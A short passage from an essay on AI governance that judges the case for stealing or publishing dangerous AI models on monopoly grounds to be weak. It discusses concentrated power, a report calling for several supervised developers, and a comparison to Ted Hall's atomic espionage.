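The monopoly argument is the weakest of the six as a case for stealing or publishing the most dangerous models. Its strongest point is that concentrated power is also dangerous. A government or company with far better AI than anyone else might escape the control of voters, courts and other states, and keeping the model secret would make that easier. This is a good reason to want several developers under outside supervision, and to resist a single national project that answers only to a president. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures, also warns against concentrated power and calls for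 dozens of companies to reach the frontier, but only under an agreement that delays superintelligence. When Hall helped a second country get the bomb, no agreement limited what either country could do with it.
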